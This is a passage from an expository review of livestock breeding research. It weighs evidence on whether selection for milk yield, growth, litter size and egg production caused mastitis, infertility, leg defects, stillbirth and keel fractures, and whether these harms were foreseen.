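3. If cows of both types released the same total number of cells, the control cows' milk would have 1.60 times the concentration.

Dilution could therefore explain nearly all of the difference. The calculation assumes that a cow's yield doesn't affect how many cells she releases, which is probably too simple. Both averages are well below 200,000 cells per millilitre, a common threshold for suspecting an infection, although some cows could still have been infected.

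Dilution can't explain the *E. coli* result in the same way. The contemporary cows had higher bacterial counts even though their larger volume of milk should have diluted the bacteria.

Even if the control cows had more infections on pasture, they could still be better at fighting *E. coli*. The infections on pasture may have come mainly from Gram-positive bacteria, against which the control cows showed less of an advantage in the laboratory. Researchers put the bacteria directly into the udder in the experiment, but on a farm bacteria first have to get through the teat, so udder shape and teat condition matter too. Modern cows may have better udders in this respect, because American breeders have had genetic evaluations for somatic cell score since 1994.

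That change could also help reconcile the pasture result with the higher mastitis costs that Jones and colleagues found, since all the cows in their study were born by 1990. To settle the question, researchers could count cases of mastitis in both lines in the same herd, identify the bacteria and measure the total number of cells each cow releases.

### Genes near the regions that changed

Ma and colleagues compared the DNA of three groups: 317 cattle that represent the Holsteins of 1964, 215 bulls born between 1975 and 1985, and 1,654 contemporary cows. They examined 45,878 markers, places in the genome where one DNA letter varies between animals. At about 40 percent of the markers, the frequency of a variant had changed by at least 10 percentage points over 40 years. They took this as an estimate of how much of the genome had been affected by selection.

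They chose 10 points as the threshold because two samples of contemporary cows hardly ever differed by more than that. But this comparison shows how much two groups from the same period differ, and leaves out most of the drift that builds up over decades. For a variant that makes up half of the copies in a population, drift over t generations has a standard deviation of about:

√(0.25 × t / 2N_e)

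With an effective population size of 100 and eight generations, this is 10 percentage points. Chance alone would then move about a third of such variants past the threshold. The figure of 100 is only an example, but a few popular bulls have fathered large numbers of modern Holsteins, so drift could be considerable.

Other evidence suggests that selection was a major cause. Nearly all of the markers above the threshold moved in the same direction during both the first and second 20 years, which would happen less consistently under drift. Some changes are also far too large for this amount of drift to explain. One variant in *ADGRG2*, a gene that other researchers have linked to male infertility, fell from 99 percent of copies in the old Holsteins to 39 percent in the current population.

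Ma and colleagues then looked for stretches of the genome where many neighbouring markers had changed, which makes drift a less likely explanation. They found 234 such regions, 125 of which contained or lay near 198 genes with known roles in fertility. They also found 67 immunity genes in or near the regions. One region holds the major histocompatibility complex, a group of genes that helps immune cells recognise infections, and contemporary cows had less genetic variety there.

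These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many fertility and immunity genes lie near 234 randomly chosen regions of the same size. Many genes affect fertility, so a search across much of the genome would find some by chance.

To link the genes to milk, the researchers used a correlation to test whether variants that raise milk yield tend to lower daughter pregnancy rate. A value of −1 would mean a perfect conflict between the two traits, and 0 would mean no conflict.

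| Markers | Correlation between effects on milk and pregnancy rate |
|---|---|
| Whole genome | −0.27 |
| All 234 regions | −0.27 |
| 125 regions with known fertility genes | −0.30 |
| 109 regions without known fertility genes | −0.21 |

The conflict was somewhat stronger near fertility genes. Ma and colleagues say this supports hitchhiking, in which a harmful variant spreads because it lies close to one that breeders favour. A difference between −0.30 and −0.21 would arise by chance about three times in a thousand if the markers were independent, but cattle inherit neighbouring markers together, so the evidence is weaker than that.

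The correlation in the 234 regions was also no stronger than in the genome as a whole. Variants that raise milk yield and lower fertility are common throughout the genome, and a single gene may affect both traits, in which case hitchhiking is not needed to explain the correlation. The genome comparison therefore provides candidate genes and a plausible mechanism, but the evidence that selection reduced fertility comes mainly from the two lines of cows.

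The evidence linking immunity to milk selection is weaker still. Ma and colleagues inferred from the selected line's higher veterinary costs that its immunity had declined. They proposed hitchhiking as a hypothesis but did not test it comparably. The infection experiments have since provided more direct evidence that the immune response changed, but they don't identify the genes responsible.

### Old and new cows on New Zealand pasture

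The Minnesota lines can't show whether American breeding for milk did more harm than breeding elsewhere, or whether more feed would prevent the harm. A New Zealand trial compared three strains of Holstein-Friesians on different amounts of feed. The strains represented New Zealand cows of the 1970s, New Zealand cows of the 1990s and North American cows of the 1990s. Macdonald, Verkerk and colleagues (2008) report three years of results in *A Comparison of Three Strains of Holstein-Friesian Grazed on Pasture*.

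The researchers divided the cows among 11 small farms, with four farms for each of the two 1990s strains and three for the 1970s strain (Pryce, Harris and colleagues, 2005, *Comparing feed allowances to inferred energy intake*). They varied the feed allowance from 4.5 to 7 tonnes of dry matter per cow per year by changing the number of cows on the land and the amount of extra feed, mostly maize. On five farms the cows ate only pasture.

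| | New Zealand, 1970s | New Zealand, 1990s | North America, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cows | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| Fat in milk | 4.65% | 4.86% | 4.26% |
| Protein in milk | 3.41% | 3.71% | 3.43% |
| Days in milk per year | 286 | 286 | 252 |
| Body condition, from 1 (thin) to 10 (fat) | 5.06 | 4.51 | 4.13 |
| Pregnant within six weeks | 69% | 69% | 54% |

The New Zealand cows of the 1990s produced the most fat and protein, 52 kilograms more of the two combined than the North American cows. Macdonald and colleagues found no interaction between strain and feed allowance for this trait.

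In the analysis by Pryce and colleagues, the 1970s cows ate more and produced more fat and protein as their allowance rose from 4.5 to 5.5 tonnes, but showed no further increase at 6 tonnes. The 1990s New Zealand cows kept responding up to 6.5 tonnes and the North American cows up to 7. This looks like an interaction between strain and allowance, even if it was too small or irregular to show up in the overall test. It also supports the idea that Minnesota's control cows failed to benefit from better husbandry because they couldn't produce much more milk.

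The ranking of the strains depended on feed for some traits but not others. The 1990s New Zealand cows produced more than the North American cows at every feed allowance. But the North American cows put about the same share of their energy into milk as the 1970s cows when feed was restricted, and a similar share to the 1990s New Zealand cows at the highest allowances. Pryce and colleagues calculated energy intake from the cows' milk, weight and body condition, so milk yield affects both the numerator and the denominator of this share. They got broadly similar results when they estimated intake from the pasture and extra feed the cows ate.

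More feed did not fix the North American cows' loss of body condition. Both New Zealand strains became fatter at higher feed allowances, but the North American cows stayed thin.

The North American cows started ovulating again after calving 4 days sooner than the 1970s strain and 10 days sooner than the 1990s New Zealand strain, but fewer of them became pregnant within six weeks. McNaughton (2003), in *A Comparison of Reproductive Performance and Physiology of Three Genotypes*, studied animals from the same trial up to the end of their second lactation. After an unsuccessful insemination, the timing of hormonal changes varied more in cows of overseas origin than in high-merit New Zealand cows. In some cows, the structure that maintains pregnancy began to break down before the body could have recognised an embryo, which might end a pregnancy at its start.

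However, McNaughton found no difference in final pregnancy rates. This doesn't necessarily contradict the lower six-week rate, because a strain can conceive more slowly and still catch up by the end of the breeding season. Her study also ended earlier than the one by Macdonald and colleagues. Slower conception still matters in New Zealand, where farmers want cows to calve together in time for the spring grass. A cow that conceives late calves late and has less time to produce milk before the season ends.

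The two 1990s strains had similar breeding values for milk, but the six-week pregnancy rate was 69 percent in the New Zealand strain and 54 percent in the American one. The 1990s New Zealand cows conceived as readily as those of the 1970s despite producing more milk, so breeding for higher yields doesn't have to reduce fertility as much as it did in American Holsteins. New Zealand's seasonal farms may have limited the decline in fertility by removing cows that conceived too late. However, the 1990s New Zealand cows were thinner than the 1970s cows and took about six days longer to start ovulating after calving.

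## From a difference between strains to a harm caused by selection

In the 1991 North Carolina trial, modern broilers had far more tibial dyschondroplasia than old ones on the same feed. That result could support three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- The harm is genetic. Modern birds carry genes that make the defect more likely, at least under the conditions of the trial.
- Commercial breeding caused it. Breeders' choices made those genes more common.
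- Selection for a particular trait, such as fast growth, caused it.

Raising the strains together directly supports only the claim that the harm is genetic. Selection may not have caused it, because strains can also diverge by chance or may have differed from the start. Even if selection is responsible, it can be hard to tell which breeding goal caused the harm. *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens*, a 2026 review, warns against blaming leg disorders on selection for growth alone, because selection also changed the birds' breast size, proportions and the way their legs carry weight. This matters because slower-growing birds would solve the problem only if growth is the cause.

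### Drift, inbreeding and different founders

Genetic drift could explain gaps smaller than the one in tibial dyschondroplasia. Researchers can test for drift by comparing several commercial strains with the 1950s strain. If drift were the only cause, each commercial strain would be equally likely to have stronger or weaker legs than the 1950s birds. The chance that five independent strains would all have weaker legs would be (1/2)^5, or about 3 percent.

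This test doesn't detect drift in the control strain. If the old birds' legs have become stronger by chance since 1957, every commercial strain will look worse beside them. So researchers also need at least two control strains with separate histories, such as the Athens-Canadian strain and the Athens Random Bred.

Commercial strains are not all independent of one another. *Evolutions in Commercial Meat Poultry Breeding*, a 2023 review by staff of the breeding company Aviagen, describes the merger of many specialised breeders into fewer companies, each with several lines. The Ross 308 and the Ross 708, for example, are both Aviagen birds. A defect found in both a Ross and a Cobb strain is therefore stronger evidence of harm caused by selection than one found in two Ross strains.

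Crosses can test for the effects of inbreeding. When birds from two unrelated strains mate, their offspring are hardly inbred, even if both parents are. If chicks from a cross between two control strains survive better than chicks of either strain, inbreeding has probably made those strains frailer.

A difference in founders is harder to correct afterwards, so researchers need a control strain with the same ancestry as the modern one. Williams, Solomon and colleagues (2000), in *Skeletal development in the meat-type chicken*, compared the leg bones of a modern broiler with those of a slower-growing control strain from the broiler's precursor stock. INRA's pigs and Minnesota's cows also meet this requirement, but the German hen lines WLA and G11 do not.

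### Siegel's high- and low-weight chickens

Commercial breeders select for several traits at once, so researchers cannot use their birds to isolate the effect of selecting for one trait. The University of Minnesota came closer to isolating that effect in dairy cows by choosing bulls only on their genetic merit for milk, but those bulls came from a national population in which breeders also selected for other traits.

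Paul Siegel's chickens at Virginia Tech provide a cleaner test. *Bidirectional Selection for Body Weight on Standing Genetic Variation* (Lillie, Honaker and colleagues, 2019) describes how the experiment began in 1957 with a cross of seven partly inbred lines of White Plymouth Rocks. From this one population, the researchers bred a high line from the heaviest birds at eight weeks of age and a low line from the lightest, and they have selected each line for the same trait ever since. Chicks from both lines hatch in the same incubators and grow up in the same pens on the same diet. By generation 55, high-line birds weighed more than ten times as much as low-line birds.

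Selection for low weight did serious harm. Some birds in the low line have a disturbed appetite, and hens that weigh less than a kilogram cannot start to lay. Because of these problems, the line stopped getting lighter at about generation 35. Breeders have selected broilers for high weight, so these problems don't explain broilers' defects, but they show that selection for a single trait can harm animals in ways nobody intended.

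Both Virginia lines came from the same population, so different founders can't explain a difference between them. Inbreeding is also an unlikely explanation, because both lines should suffer from it to a similar extent. Lillie and colleagues give effective population sizes of 32 for the high line and 38 for the low line, which imply expected inbreeding coefficients of about 58 and 51 percent, respectively, after 55 generations.

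Drift remains a problem because, in populations this small, chance alone could separate the two lines by about one standard deviation in a trait with a heritability of 0.4. The difference in body weight is far too large to be explained by drift, but a moderate difference in bone strength or immunity could be. Siegel's experiment has only one high line and one low line. With three high lines from the same base population, researchers could see whether a side effect appeared in all of them.

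The researchers also bred an unselected subline from each line, starting at generation 44. If selection for high weight were causing a defect, the defect might keep worsening in the selected high line but not in its unselected subline. The two share their first 44 generations, so a difference already present in 1957 could not produce this result.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

The microbiologist Richard Lenski's experiment with *E. coli* illustrates the value of replication. In 1988 he began growing twelve populations from a single ancestral strain in identical flasks with limited glucose. His laboratory moved 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask every day and froze a sample every 500 generations. Researchers can thaw the ancestors and grow them in the same flask as their descendants, so the experiment has a control that does not drift.

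All twelve populations came to grow better on glucose than their ancestor and lost the ability to feed on ribose, another sugar. Only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, after more than 30,000 generations. If Lenski had kept only that population, he could not have told which changes were typical of life on glucose and which depended on luck.

The frozen samples also helped explain the exception, the population that used citrate. Lenski's group thawed bacteria from different points in its history and let them evolve again. Some of the later samples evolved the ability to use citrate a second time, but the original ancestor did not, which suggests that an earlier mutation had made this ability more likely to evolve.

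Replication doesn't explain why a change recurs. The bacteria repeatedly lost the ability to use ribose because the genes for using it mutate unusually often and losing them gives a small advantage when growing on glucose. Similarly, if all commercial broilers had weak legs, researchers would still need to find out whether growth, breast size or something else was responsible.

### Harmful genes beside useful ones

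A gene for weak legs could have spread because it lies next to a gene for growth, as Ma and colleagues proposed for infertility in Holsteins. Selection would still have caused the harm, but breeders could remove the harmful gene without giving up any growth, which would be impossible if a single gene affected both traits.

To distinguish the two cases, researchers can cross a modern strain with an old one and let the descendants interbreed for many generations. At first, birds that inherit the growth gene nearly always inherit a neighbouring harmful gene too, but chromosomes exchange pieces in each generation, so more and more birds have one without the other. If the fast-growing birds still have weak legs at the end, a neighbouring gene is probably not the cause.

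The Virginia researchers made a cross of this kind. According to *Imputation-Based Fine-Mapping*, they started with 29 birds from the high line and 30 from the low line, all from generation 40. *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* reports that 907 chicks hatched in the 15th generation of the cross, and that the researchers weighed 852 of them at eight weeks.

Lillie and colleagues used the cross to find genes that affect weight, not leg defects, but one result shows how neighbouring genes can interfere with selection. At one marker on chromosome 1, the high line's variant raises weight by about 26 grams. At another, about 2.8 million DNA letters away, the high line's variant lowers it by about 7 grams. They suggest that selection acted on the whole stretch between the two markers, favouring it in the low line and removing it from the high line. If selection for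 high weight can spread a variant that makes birds lighter, it could also spread one that weakens their legs.

### Husbandry that suits one strain

A trial's conditions may suit either the old or the modern strain better, which can make the other look unhealthy. Alberta's three strains, for example, all ate diets designed for the newest one. Researchers can address this by raising every strain under several kinds of husbandry, as the North Carolina trials did with feed.

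A comparison in one well-run research building may not predict how the strains would rank on an ordinary farm. Aviagen raises siblings of its breeding birds on farms with lower hygiene and compares the results with those from its cleanest farms. It reports genetic correlations between the two settings of 0.4 to 0.7 for broiler weight and 0.45 to 0.9 for survival. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same genes do best in both.

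Crop researchers routinely deal with this problem in era trials, where they grow varieties from successive decades side by side. American maize breeders have grown hybrids dating from the 1930s onwards, remaking the old ones by crossing their inbred parent lines. They plant the hybrids at several densities, because modern maize outyields old maize mainly when the plants are crowded. Much of the improvement from breeding would not show up in a trial with widely spaced plants.

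Era trials also include several varieties from each decade. This shows how much varieties of the same age differ, and so whether an apparent trend could come from an unusual choice of variety. If strains of the same date differ in a trait with a standard deviation of s, the difference between one old and one new strain has a standard error of 1.4s, even if researchers measure each strain perfectly. With five strains from each date, the standard error falls to 0.6s.

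Results from a single strain of chicken can be misleading. For *In pursuit of a better broiler* (2022), Santos, Widowski and colleagues at the University of Guelph raised 14 commercial strains and grouped them by growth rate. One group contained four slower-growing strains that gained 50 to 51 grams a day. Tibial dyschondroplasia affected 17 percent of the birds examined in one of these strains, 9 percent in another and none in the other two. The researchers examined only about two dozen birds per strain, so chance may explain some of the variation. Still, a researcher who had picked one strain to represent the group could have reported anything from no defect to a serious problem.

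The 2015 control strain at Arkansas partly solves this problem because it combines birds from three companies. But a mixed strain gives only an average, so it cannot show how much the original strains differed.

### Slowing growth by restricting feed

If modern genes cause harm through rapid growth, slowing the growth of modern birds should reduce the harm. Researchers can slow growth by giving the birds less feed or a less nutritious diet. Like the German experiment that stopped hens from laying, this changes the suspected cause without changing the genes.

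In *The Effect of Morphology on Walking Ability in the Modern Broiler* (2003), Corr, Gentle and colleagues compared a selected strain with a relaxed strain, one without continued selection. They gave some birds of each strain unlimited feed, restricted the others, and killed every bird at the same weight, 2.4 kilograms. Compared with the relaxed birds, the selected birds on unlimited feed walked more slowly, took shorter, wider steps with their toes turned out, and kept both feet on the ground for longer. Corr and colleagues interpret this gait as a way to stay stable when a large breast moves the centre of gravity forward and the legs are short for the body's weight.

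*Avian gait analysis*, a thesis on the same kinds of birds, reports that the fully fed selected birds had more breast muscle and shorter, wider legs than restricted birds of their own strain. Their bones were immature and contained less mineral. Neither total weight nor differences in genes can explain this, because the two groups weighed the same and came from the same strain. Fast growth on unlimited feed therefore seems to be part of how the strain's genes lead to poor walking.

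But birds on restricted feed take longer to reach 2.4 kilograms, so they are older when researchers examine them. That extra time may be how slower growth helps, since the bones can develop further before they have to carry a heavy body. A chicken's skeleton matures at about 23 to 27 weeks, according to Santos and colleagues, long after a modern broiler reaches market weight.

Restricting feed changes activity as well as growth. *Effect of Feed Restriction on the Behaviour and Welfare of Broiler Chickens* reports that restricted birds were more active, even after the restriction ended. Exercise alone can improve bones and walking. A better experiment would also encourage some fully fed birds to exercise, for instance by placing their feed and water far apart.

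The results for bones conflict. *Effect of Dietary Nutrient Density on Small Intestinal Phosphate Transport* describes an experiment in which a low-energy diet reduced leg deformities without improving bone structure or composition. In another experiment, slower growth improved mobility and reduced skeletal disease. In a third, severe restriction made bones shorter and narrower. Slower growth may therefore protect legs mainly by reducing the load on them rather than by improving the bone itself.

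Even if restricting feed prevents lameness, it can leave birds hungry. Farmers already limit the feed of broilers' parents to keep them healthy and fertile. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* reports that the restriction is more severe for faster-growing types and that hunger is a major welfare concern. Genes for rapid growth therefore put these birds at risk of disease unless their feed is restricted enough to leave them hungry.

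### Comparing birds of equal weight

Another approach is to leave growth unrestricted and adjust for differences in weight afterwards. In 2001, Kestin, Gordon and colleagues reported on 13 types of chicken on two diets, one of which slowed growth. Birds on that diet were less lame, and slower-growing types were generally less lame too. When the researchers adjusted for body weight, many of these differences disappeared, though lameness still varied with age.

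The adjustment suggests that many modern birds are lame because they are heavy, and that a modern bird would walk much like a slower-growing one if it weighed the same. Selection would still be responsible, as with heat tolerance, because it made the birds heavy.

The Guelph experiment shows how much the result depends on whether researchers match birds by age or by weight. The table compares the shin bones of conventional broilers with those of the group that gained 50 to 51 grams a day:

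| | Conventional, 48 days | Slower-growing, 48 days | Slower-growing, 62 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 3,264 g | 2,359 g | 3,185 g |
| Force needed to break the bone | 363 N | 284 N | 319 N |
| Force per kilogram of body weight | 111 N | 121 N | 100 N |
| Bone length | 116.9 mm | 112.5 mm | 128.3 mm |

At the same age, the conventional birds had stronger bones, but their bones were slightly weaker relative to body weight. The difference relative to body weight was small enough to be due to chance, although the conventional birds' bones were significantly weaker by this measure than those of the slowest-growing strains. At nearly equal body weight, the conventional birds' bones were 14 percent stronger and 9 percent shorter. Santos and colleagues concluded that differences in walking ability may come from body shape rather than weak bones.

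Dividing bone strength by body weight can itself mislead. Across all the strains, strength per kilogram fell from 132 newtons at the lighter target weight to 105 at the heavier one. A heavy strain will therefore look weak on this measure even if its bones are normal for its size, as with the gut in Alberta. *Influence of growth rate on the immature skeleton* also found that fast-growing birds had stronger bones, but weaker ones after adjusting for weight. However, the outer part of their bone was more porous, which is better evidence of a real difference in quality.

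Comparing birds at equal weight is especially awkward with the oldest control strains. Alberta's 1957 birds had a predicted mature weight of about 2.4 kilograms, which the Ross 308 passed before six weeks. Matching the two strains at that weight would mean comparing a modern chick with a 1957 adult. Researchers can avoid this by using younger modern birds, but then they miss defects that appear only near market weight.

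Some results don't fit the idea that fast growth causes leg defects. Shim's doctoral thesis (2010) found that faster growth was associated with less twisted leg and less tibial dyschondroplasia, possibly because birds with bad legs reach the feeder less often and so grow more slowly. *Differences in Tibia Shape in Organically Reared Chicken Lines* notes that rotated shin bones also occur in slow-growing types. Fast growth can still be an important cause of leg problems even if it isn't the only one.

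Less evidence is available about the heart, and the Delaware and Alberta comparisons differed on whether modern birds' hearts are small for their size. The National Provisioner's *Researchers study growth rate regimen's relation to animal welfare* describes a University of Georgia study in which Prafulla Regmi and his colleagues compared the skeletons and hearts of broilers on slow and fast growth regimens and looked for links to lameness, ascites and woody breast. According to Canadian Poultry's *Study finds moderate growth restriction could improve broiler welfare*, the poultry industry helped fund the work, and the team concluded that moderate restriction could improve welfare. That conclusion is broad and doesn't establish that slower growth prevents heart failure. Researchers could test this by restricting the feed of both old and modern birds and counting deaths from ascites.

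### Are the comparisons out of date?

Breeders can object that these experiments describe birds nobody raises any more. The commercial broilers in the main comparisons date from 1991 to 2015, and breeders have since changed their goals. According to Aviagen's review, the company excludes every bird with a leg defect from breeding and has measured the oxygen in birds' blood since 1991 to select against heart and lung problems. The review cites a 2013 report that welfare traits made up 18 to 33 percent of the breeding goal for broilers, depending on the company.

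Aviagen also argues that growth and health conflict only mildly. In one group of its birds, the genetic correlation between body weight and leg defects was 0.24. Even with a correlation this low, selecting for weight over many generations could cause considerable harm. If breeders selected only for weight and raised it by ten genetic standard deviations, the tendency towards leg defects would rise by about 2.4 genetic standard deviations, assuming the correlation stayed the same.

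But a correlation of 0.24 leaves breeders many good birds to choose from. If the two traits were unrelated, 25 percent of birds would be better than average for both. With a correlation of 0.24 and normally distributed traits, about 21 percent still are. A company can improve both traits at once by breeding from these birds. Aviagen reports that its birds' genetic values for weight, leg strength, blood oxygen and survival all rose between 2005 and 2022, and that the Ross 308's walking improved steadily from 2016 to 2022.

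These trends come from the company that sells the birds. Genetic values also measure changes in a tendency, not how many birds on farms are lame. For independent support, Aviagen points to Canadian government data, in which leg problems in chickens fell between 1995 and 2022 and ascites became much less common. A change in the definition of leg problems in 2008 temporarily raised the figures. More importantly, the data have the usual weakness of farm records, and Aviagen itself credits the fall in ascites to both breeding and management.

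The Guelph experiment provides independent evidence from birds raised together. Santos and colleagues examined 54 conventional broilers at 48 days and found no tibial dyschondroplasia, so the true rate was probably below about 5.5 percent. In North Carolina in 1991, almost half of the modern birds on modern feed had the defect. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Guelph team cut the bones open instead of X-raying them and gave all the birds a feed designed for slower growth. But the difference is large and consistent with the decline that Siegel and colleagues found in Cobb's breeding records.

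Other leg problems persist. Santos and colleagues cite estimates that 14 to 30 percent of broilers worldwide walk poorly. *Genetic basis of leg health and its relationship with body weight* (Kapell, Hocking and colleagues, 2017) reports tibial dyschondroplasia in 4 to 23 percent of turkeys, depending on the line, and bent legs in 5 to 15 percent. Several of these researchers worked for Aviagen, so the turkey figures do not come from critics of the industry. However, the figures describe purebred lines and farmers raise crosses, so rates on farms may differ.

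Aviagen also cites a Dutch project that compared conventional farms with farms in two higher-welfare schemes. The farms differed much less when the researchers scored only the birds' condition, not features such as breed and enrichment. Aviagen takes this as evidence that good management can give conventional birds equally good welfare. But the schemes used slower-growing birds as well as different husbandry, so the comparison cannot show how conventional and slower-growing birds would fare under the same management.

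The objection therefore holds for tibial dyschondroplasia, since the rate from 1991 no longer describes modern broilers. It does not undermine the claim that earlier breeding caused the defect, and breeders' success in selecting against it confirms that genes contribute to it. To find out how much harm remains, researchers would have to raise current strains from several companies beside the control strains, on more than one feed. They would also need to repeat the comparison regularly, because breeding decisions take about four years to affect the birds on farms.

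## Which harms had been foreseen

Comparing modern animals with an old strain can reveal a harm only after the modern animals have it. A warning published in advance would have been more useful, so this section covers whether anyone gave one.

### A test for foresight

A harm counts as foreseen if, before it was common, someone published a warning that named both the harm and the selection that would cause it. For example, a 1960 warning that selection for fast growth would give broilers defective leg cartilage would count. A warning only that this selection would harm their health would be too general, because any later disease would seem to confirm it. Breeders have changed so many traits that such a warning was almost certain to come true.

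For a warning to count as foresight, the selection it named must also have caused the harm. Old strains help to establish this, so they are needed to judge warnings as well as to measure harms.

Surveys are rare, so it is hard to tell when a harm became common. The first report from farms dates it only roughly, because farmers can overlook a harm for years. A warning published shortly before that report may have come after the harm was already common.

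The table applies the test to four harms. Its dates are the earliest in the studies discussed in this section, and older warnings may exist.

| Harm | First specific warning | First report from farms | Comparison with an old strain | Breeders' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibial dyschondroplasia in broilers | None known before the farm reports; link to growth proposed in 1972 | 1970 | 1994 | Records of leg defects by 1983; X-rays for this defect from 1990 |
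| Stillbirth in pigs | 1995, from selection experiments | 2002 | 2003 | Records of piglet deaths by 2001; start of selection unclear |
| Keel fractures in hens | 1992, but only for weak bones in general | 2008 | 2004 for all bones, 2018 for keels | Unclear |
| Susceptibility to mastitis in cows | Not traced | Not traced | 1994 for health costs, 2022 for infection | American evaluations of cell counts from 1994 |

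"Not traced" marks a gap in this history and doesn't mean that nobody gave a warning.

### Leg defects in broilers

Scientists described tibial dyschondroplasia before farmers reported it. *The Genetics of Leg Abnormalities in Poultry* (Mercer, 1983) credits the first major study to Leach and Nesheim, who in 1965 found the defect in 7 to 25 percent of birds from four commercial meat strains. They also showed that breeding could make it more common. In a single generation, they bred one line with an incidence of 41 percent and another with 16 percent from a population with an incidence of 10 to 15 percent.

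Reports from British farms followed in 1970, with 0.5 to 2 percent of birds affected. By 1972, researchers had found the defect in 30 to 40 percent of birds in affected American flocks. *Tibial dyschondroplasia, a cartilage abnormality in poultry* (Sauveur and Mongin, 1978) places the first major economic losses between 1970 and 1975.

Nobody appears to have foreseen this harm. The 1965 study was an early description of the defect, but neither review presents it as a warning that selection for growth would make the defect common. In 1972, Wise and Jennings proposed a link to growth, suggesting that a heavy body puts pressure on the growing end of the bone and restricts its blood supply. In 1978, when farmers were already losing money, Sauveur and Mongin blamed intensive selection for muscle.

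The link to growth was also hard to see. In Leach and Nesheim's experiment, the line with less of the defect was heavier, the opposite of the pattern on farms. Mercer notes that slower growth in affected birds could also hide the link within a flock.

Feed was a plausible alternative cause. Sauveur and Mongin report that 43 percent of birds from a strain not selected for the defect developed it on a purified diet high in chloride. The North Carolina trial showed that ordinary modern feed did not have this effect on birds of the 1950s type. The trial therefore traced a known harm to modern genes, partly in combination with modern feed, and measured how much its incidence had risen since 1957.

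Breeders had acted against leg defects before this result. Mercer's thesis used records of leg defects from three commercial lines, so the records must have existed by 1983. Kapell, Hill and colleagues report in *Twenty-five years of selection for improved leg health in purebred broiler lines* (2012) that Aviagen strengthened its selection against leg defects after Mercer and Hill published an analysis of these lines in 1984. It is unclear when the selection began. One member of the scoring team had worked there since 1965, but Kapell and colleagues don't say what the team scored then.

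### Stillbirth in pigs

Stillbirth comes closest to passing the test. Canario and colleagues cite a 1995 review by Blasco and colleagues, which covered selection experiments in which piglet survival had declined, and a large 2002 study that found a similar decline in French herds. The review came first, but French breeders had strongly emphasized litter size since about 1990, so stillbirths may already have been rising when the review appeared.

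An older result is harder to classify. In 1972, Vangen reported more deaths before birth in pigs selected for lean growth, which French breeders were also selecting for. Deaths in the womb differ from deaths during birth, so under a strict reading of the test, this was not a warning of stillbirth. Still, a breeder who took it seriously would have had good reason to count both kinds of death.

Breeders could also have taken the simple precaution of selecting for the number of piglets born alive instead of the total number born. Canario and colleagues expected this to prevent a further rise in stillbirths.

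Later commercial records suggest that breeders can raise litter size without raising mortality. 3tres3's *Genetic and phenotypic time trends of litter size* (2024) summarises a study by Zak, Granados and Lewis, who blame higher mortality on breeding programmes that selected for litter size and neglected survival. In every year of the records they analysed, larger litters lost a greater share of their piglets. But mortality at a given litter size fell between 2001 and 2022, and each additional piglet raised mortality by less. Better husbandry could explain part of the improvement, although the pigs' estimated breeding values for mortality also improved between 2012 and 2022.

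The 2002 farm study had already shown that survival was getting worse. INRA bred pigs from old semen and showed that genetic change had caused at least part of the rise in stillbirths. It also estimated the size of the genetic effect.

### Keel fractures in hens

Keel damage in chickens predates modern egg production. *Explanations for keel bone fractures in laying hens* (Toscano, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) describes how Charles Darwin examined 12 breeds of chicken in 1868 and found deformed breastbones in up to 88 percent of the birds. In 1937, Warren attributed crooked keels to genes, perches and a lack of vitamin D. According to Canadian Poultry Magazine, a 1955 study showed that selection could change how prone chickens were to keel deformity.

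None of these was a warning that selection for eggs would break hens' keels. The early authors may also have counted bent and broken keels together.

Scientists have studied the bones of laying hens since the 1950s, but mainly because of osteoporosis, according to *A Descriptive Study of Keel Bone Fractures in Hens and Roosters*. In 1992, Whitehead and Wilson suggested that osteoporosis came partly from breeding light, efficient hens that lay at a high rate for a long time. They did not mention the keel, so a breeder who followed up their suggestion might have checked only wings and legs. The earliest farm survey of keel fractures that Toscano and colleagues cite dates from 2008.

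By then, Budgell and Silversides had compared bone breakage in general between commercial hens and an older type. In *Bone breakage in three strains of end-of-lay hens* (2004), they dissected hens at 72 weeks of age and found old fractures in about 11 percent of one commercial line and 12 percent of another, but in none of the hens from a heritage line of Brown Leghorns.

Later comparisons of keels gave less consistent results. Eusemann, Baulain and colleagues (2018), in *Radiographic examination of keel bone damage in living laying hens*, X-rayed 97 hens from five lines at three ages. The less productive of the two brown lines had fewer fractures, but every hen in R11, a white line with equally low egg production, had a bent keel.

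Birds that lay even fewer eggs seem to break their keels less often. Kittelsen, Gretarsson and colleagues (2021), in *Keel bone fractures are more prevalent in White Leghorn hens*, found fewer fractures in red jungle fowl than in White Leghorns. *Keel bone damage and associated physiological parameters in traditional chicken breeds* reports fractures in a commercial hybrid but none in two types of hen that laid fewer than 100 eggs a year. The difference between White Leghorns and jungle fowl could come from any change since domestication, including changes from long before modern breeding companies existed.

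The role of egg production is still disputed. *What is the evidence that egg production is a cause of bone*, an article hosted by the breeding company Lohmann, calls the link between high egg production and poor bone quality a "meme". Toscano and colleagues consider high production a likely major cause, but not the only one. They point out that new fractures level off after about 49 weeks of age, although hens keep laying at a high rate.

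The German experiment that stopped hens from laying is better evidence of a link between laying and keel fractures than the comparisons between lines are. It supports Whitehead and Wilson's general concern, but their warning was too broad to count as a prediction of these fractures.

Selection for bone strength has been a possible remedy for about two decades. In an experiment that Toscano and colleagues describe, all the hens in a line selected for strong bones had normal keels after seven generations, compared with 60 percent in a line selected for weak bones. It is unclear when commercial breeders began to select for this trait, or how widely they did so.

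### Susceptibility to mastitis in cows

Dating the harm in the case of mastitis would require a report showing that cows bred for high yields were more susceptible to it than their predecessors. An early report of the disease alone would not be enough, because cows had mastitis before modern selection.

In 1994, Jones and colleagues found higher mastitis costs in the Minnesota herd's selected line than in its control line. Because the cows shared a herd, the extra cost could be attributed to genes rather than husbandry. Later infection experiments also found a difference in how the cows' immune systems responded to bacteria, which ordinary farm records would not show.

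American genetic evaluations for somatic cell score began the same year the cost comparison appeared. They must have taken time to prepare, so the published comparison probably did not prompt them.

### Measuring new traits in old animals

Canario and colleagues point out that the adverse effects of selection are hard to detect because breeding programmes do not routinely record the affected traits. Researchers with old animals or semen can still measure these traits, even if nobody thought of them when the strain was founded. For example, INRA's researchers measured piglets' umbilical cords and liver glycogen more than two decades after the 1977 boars were born.

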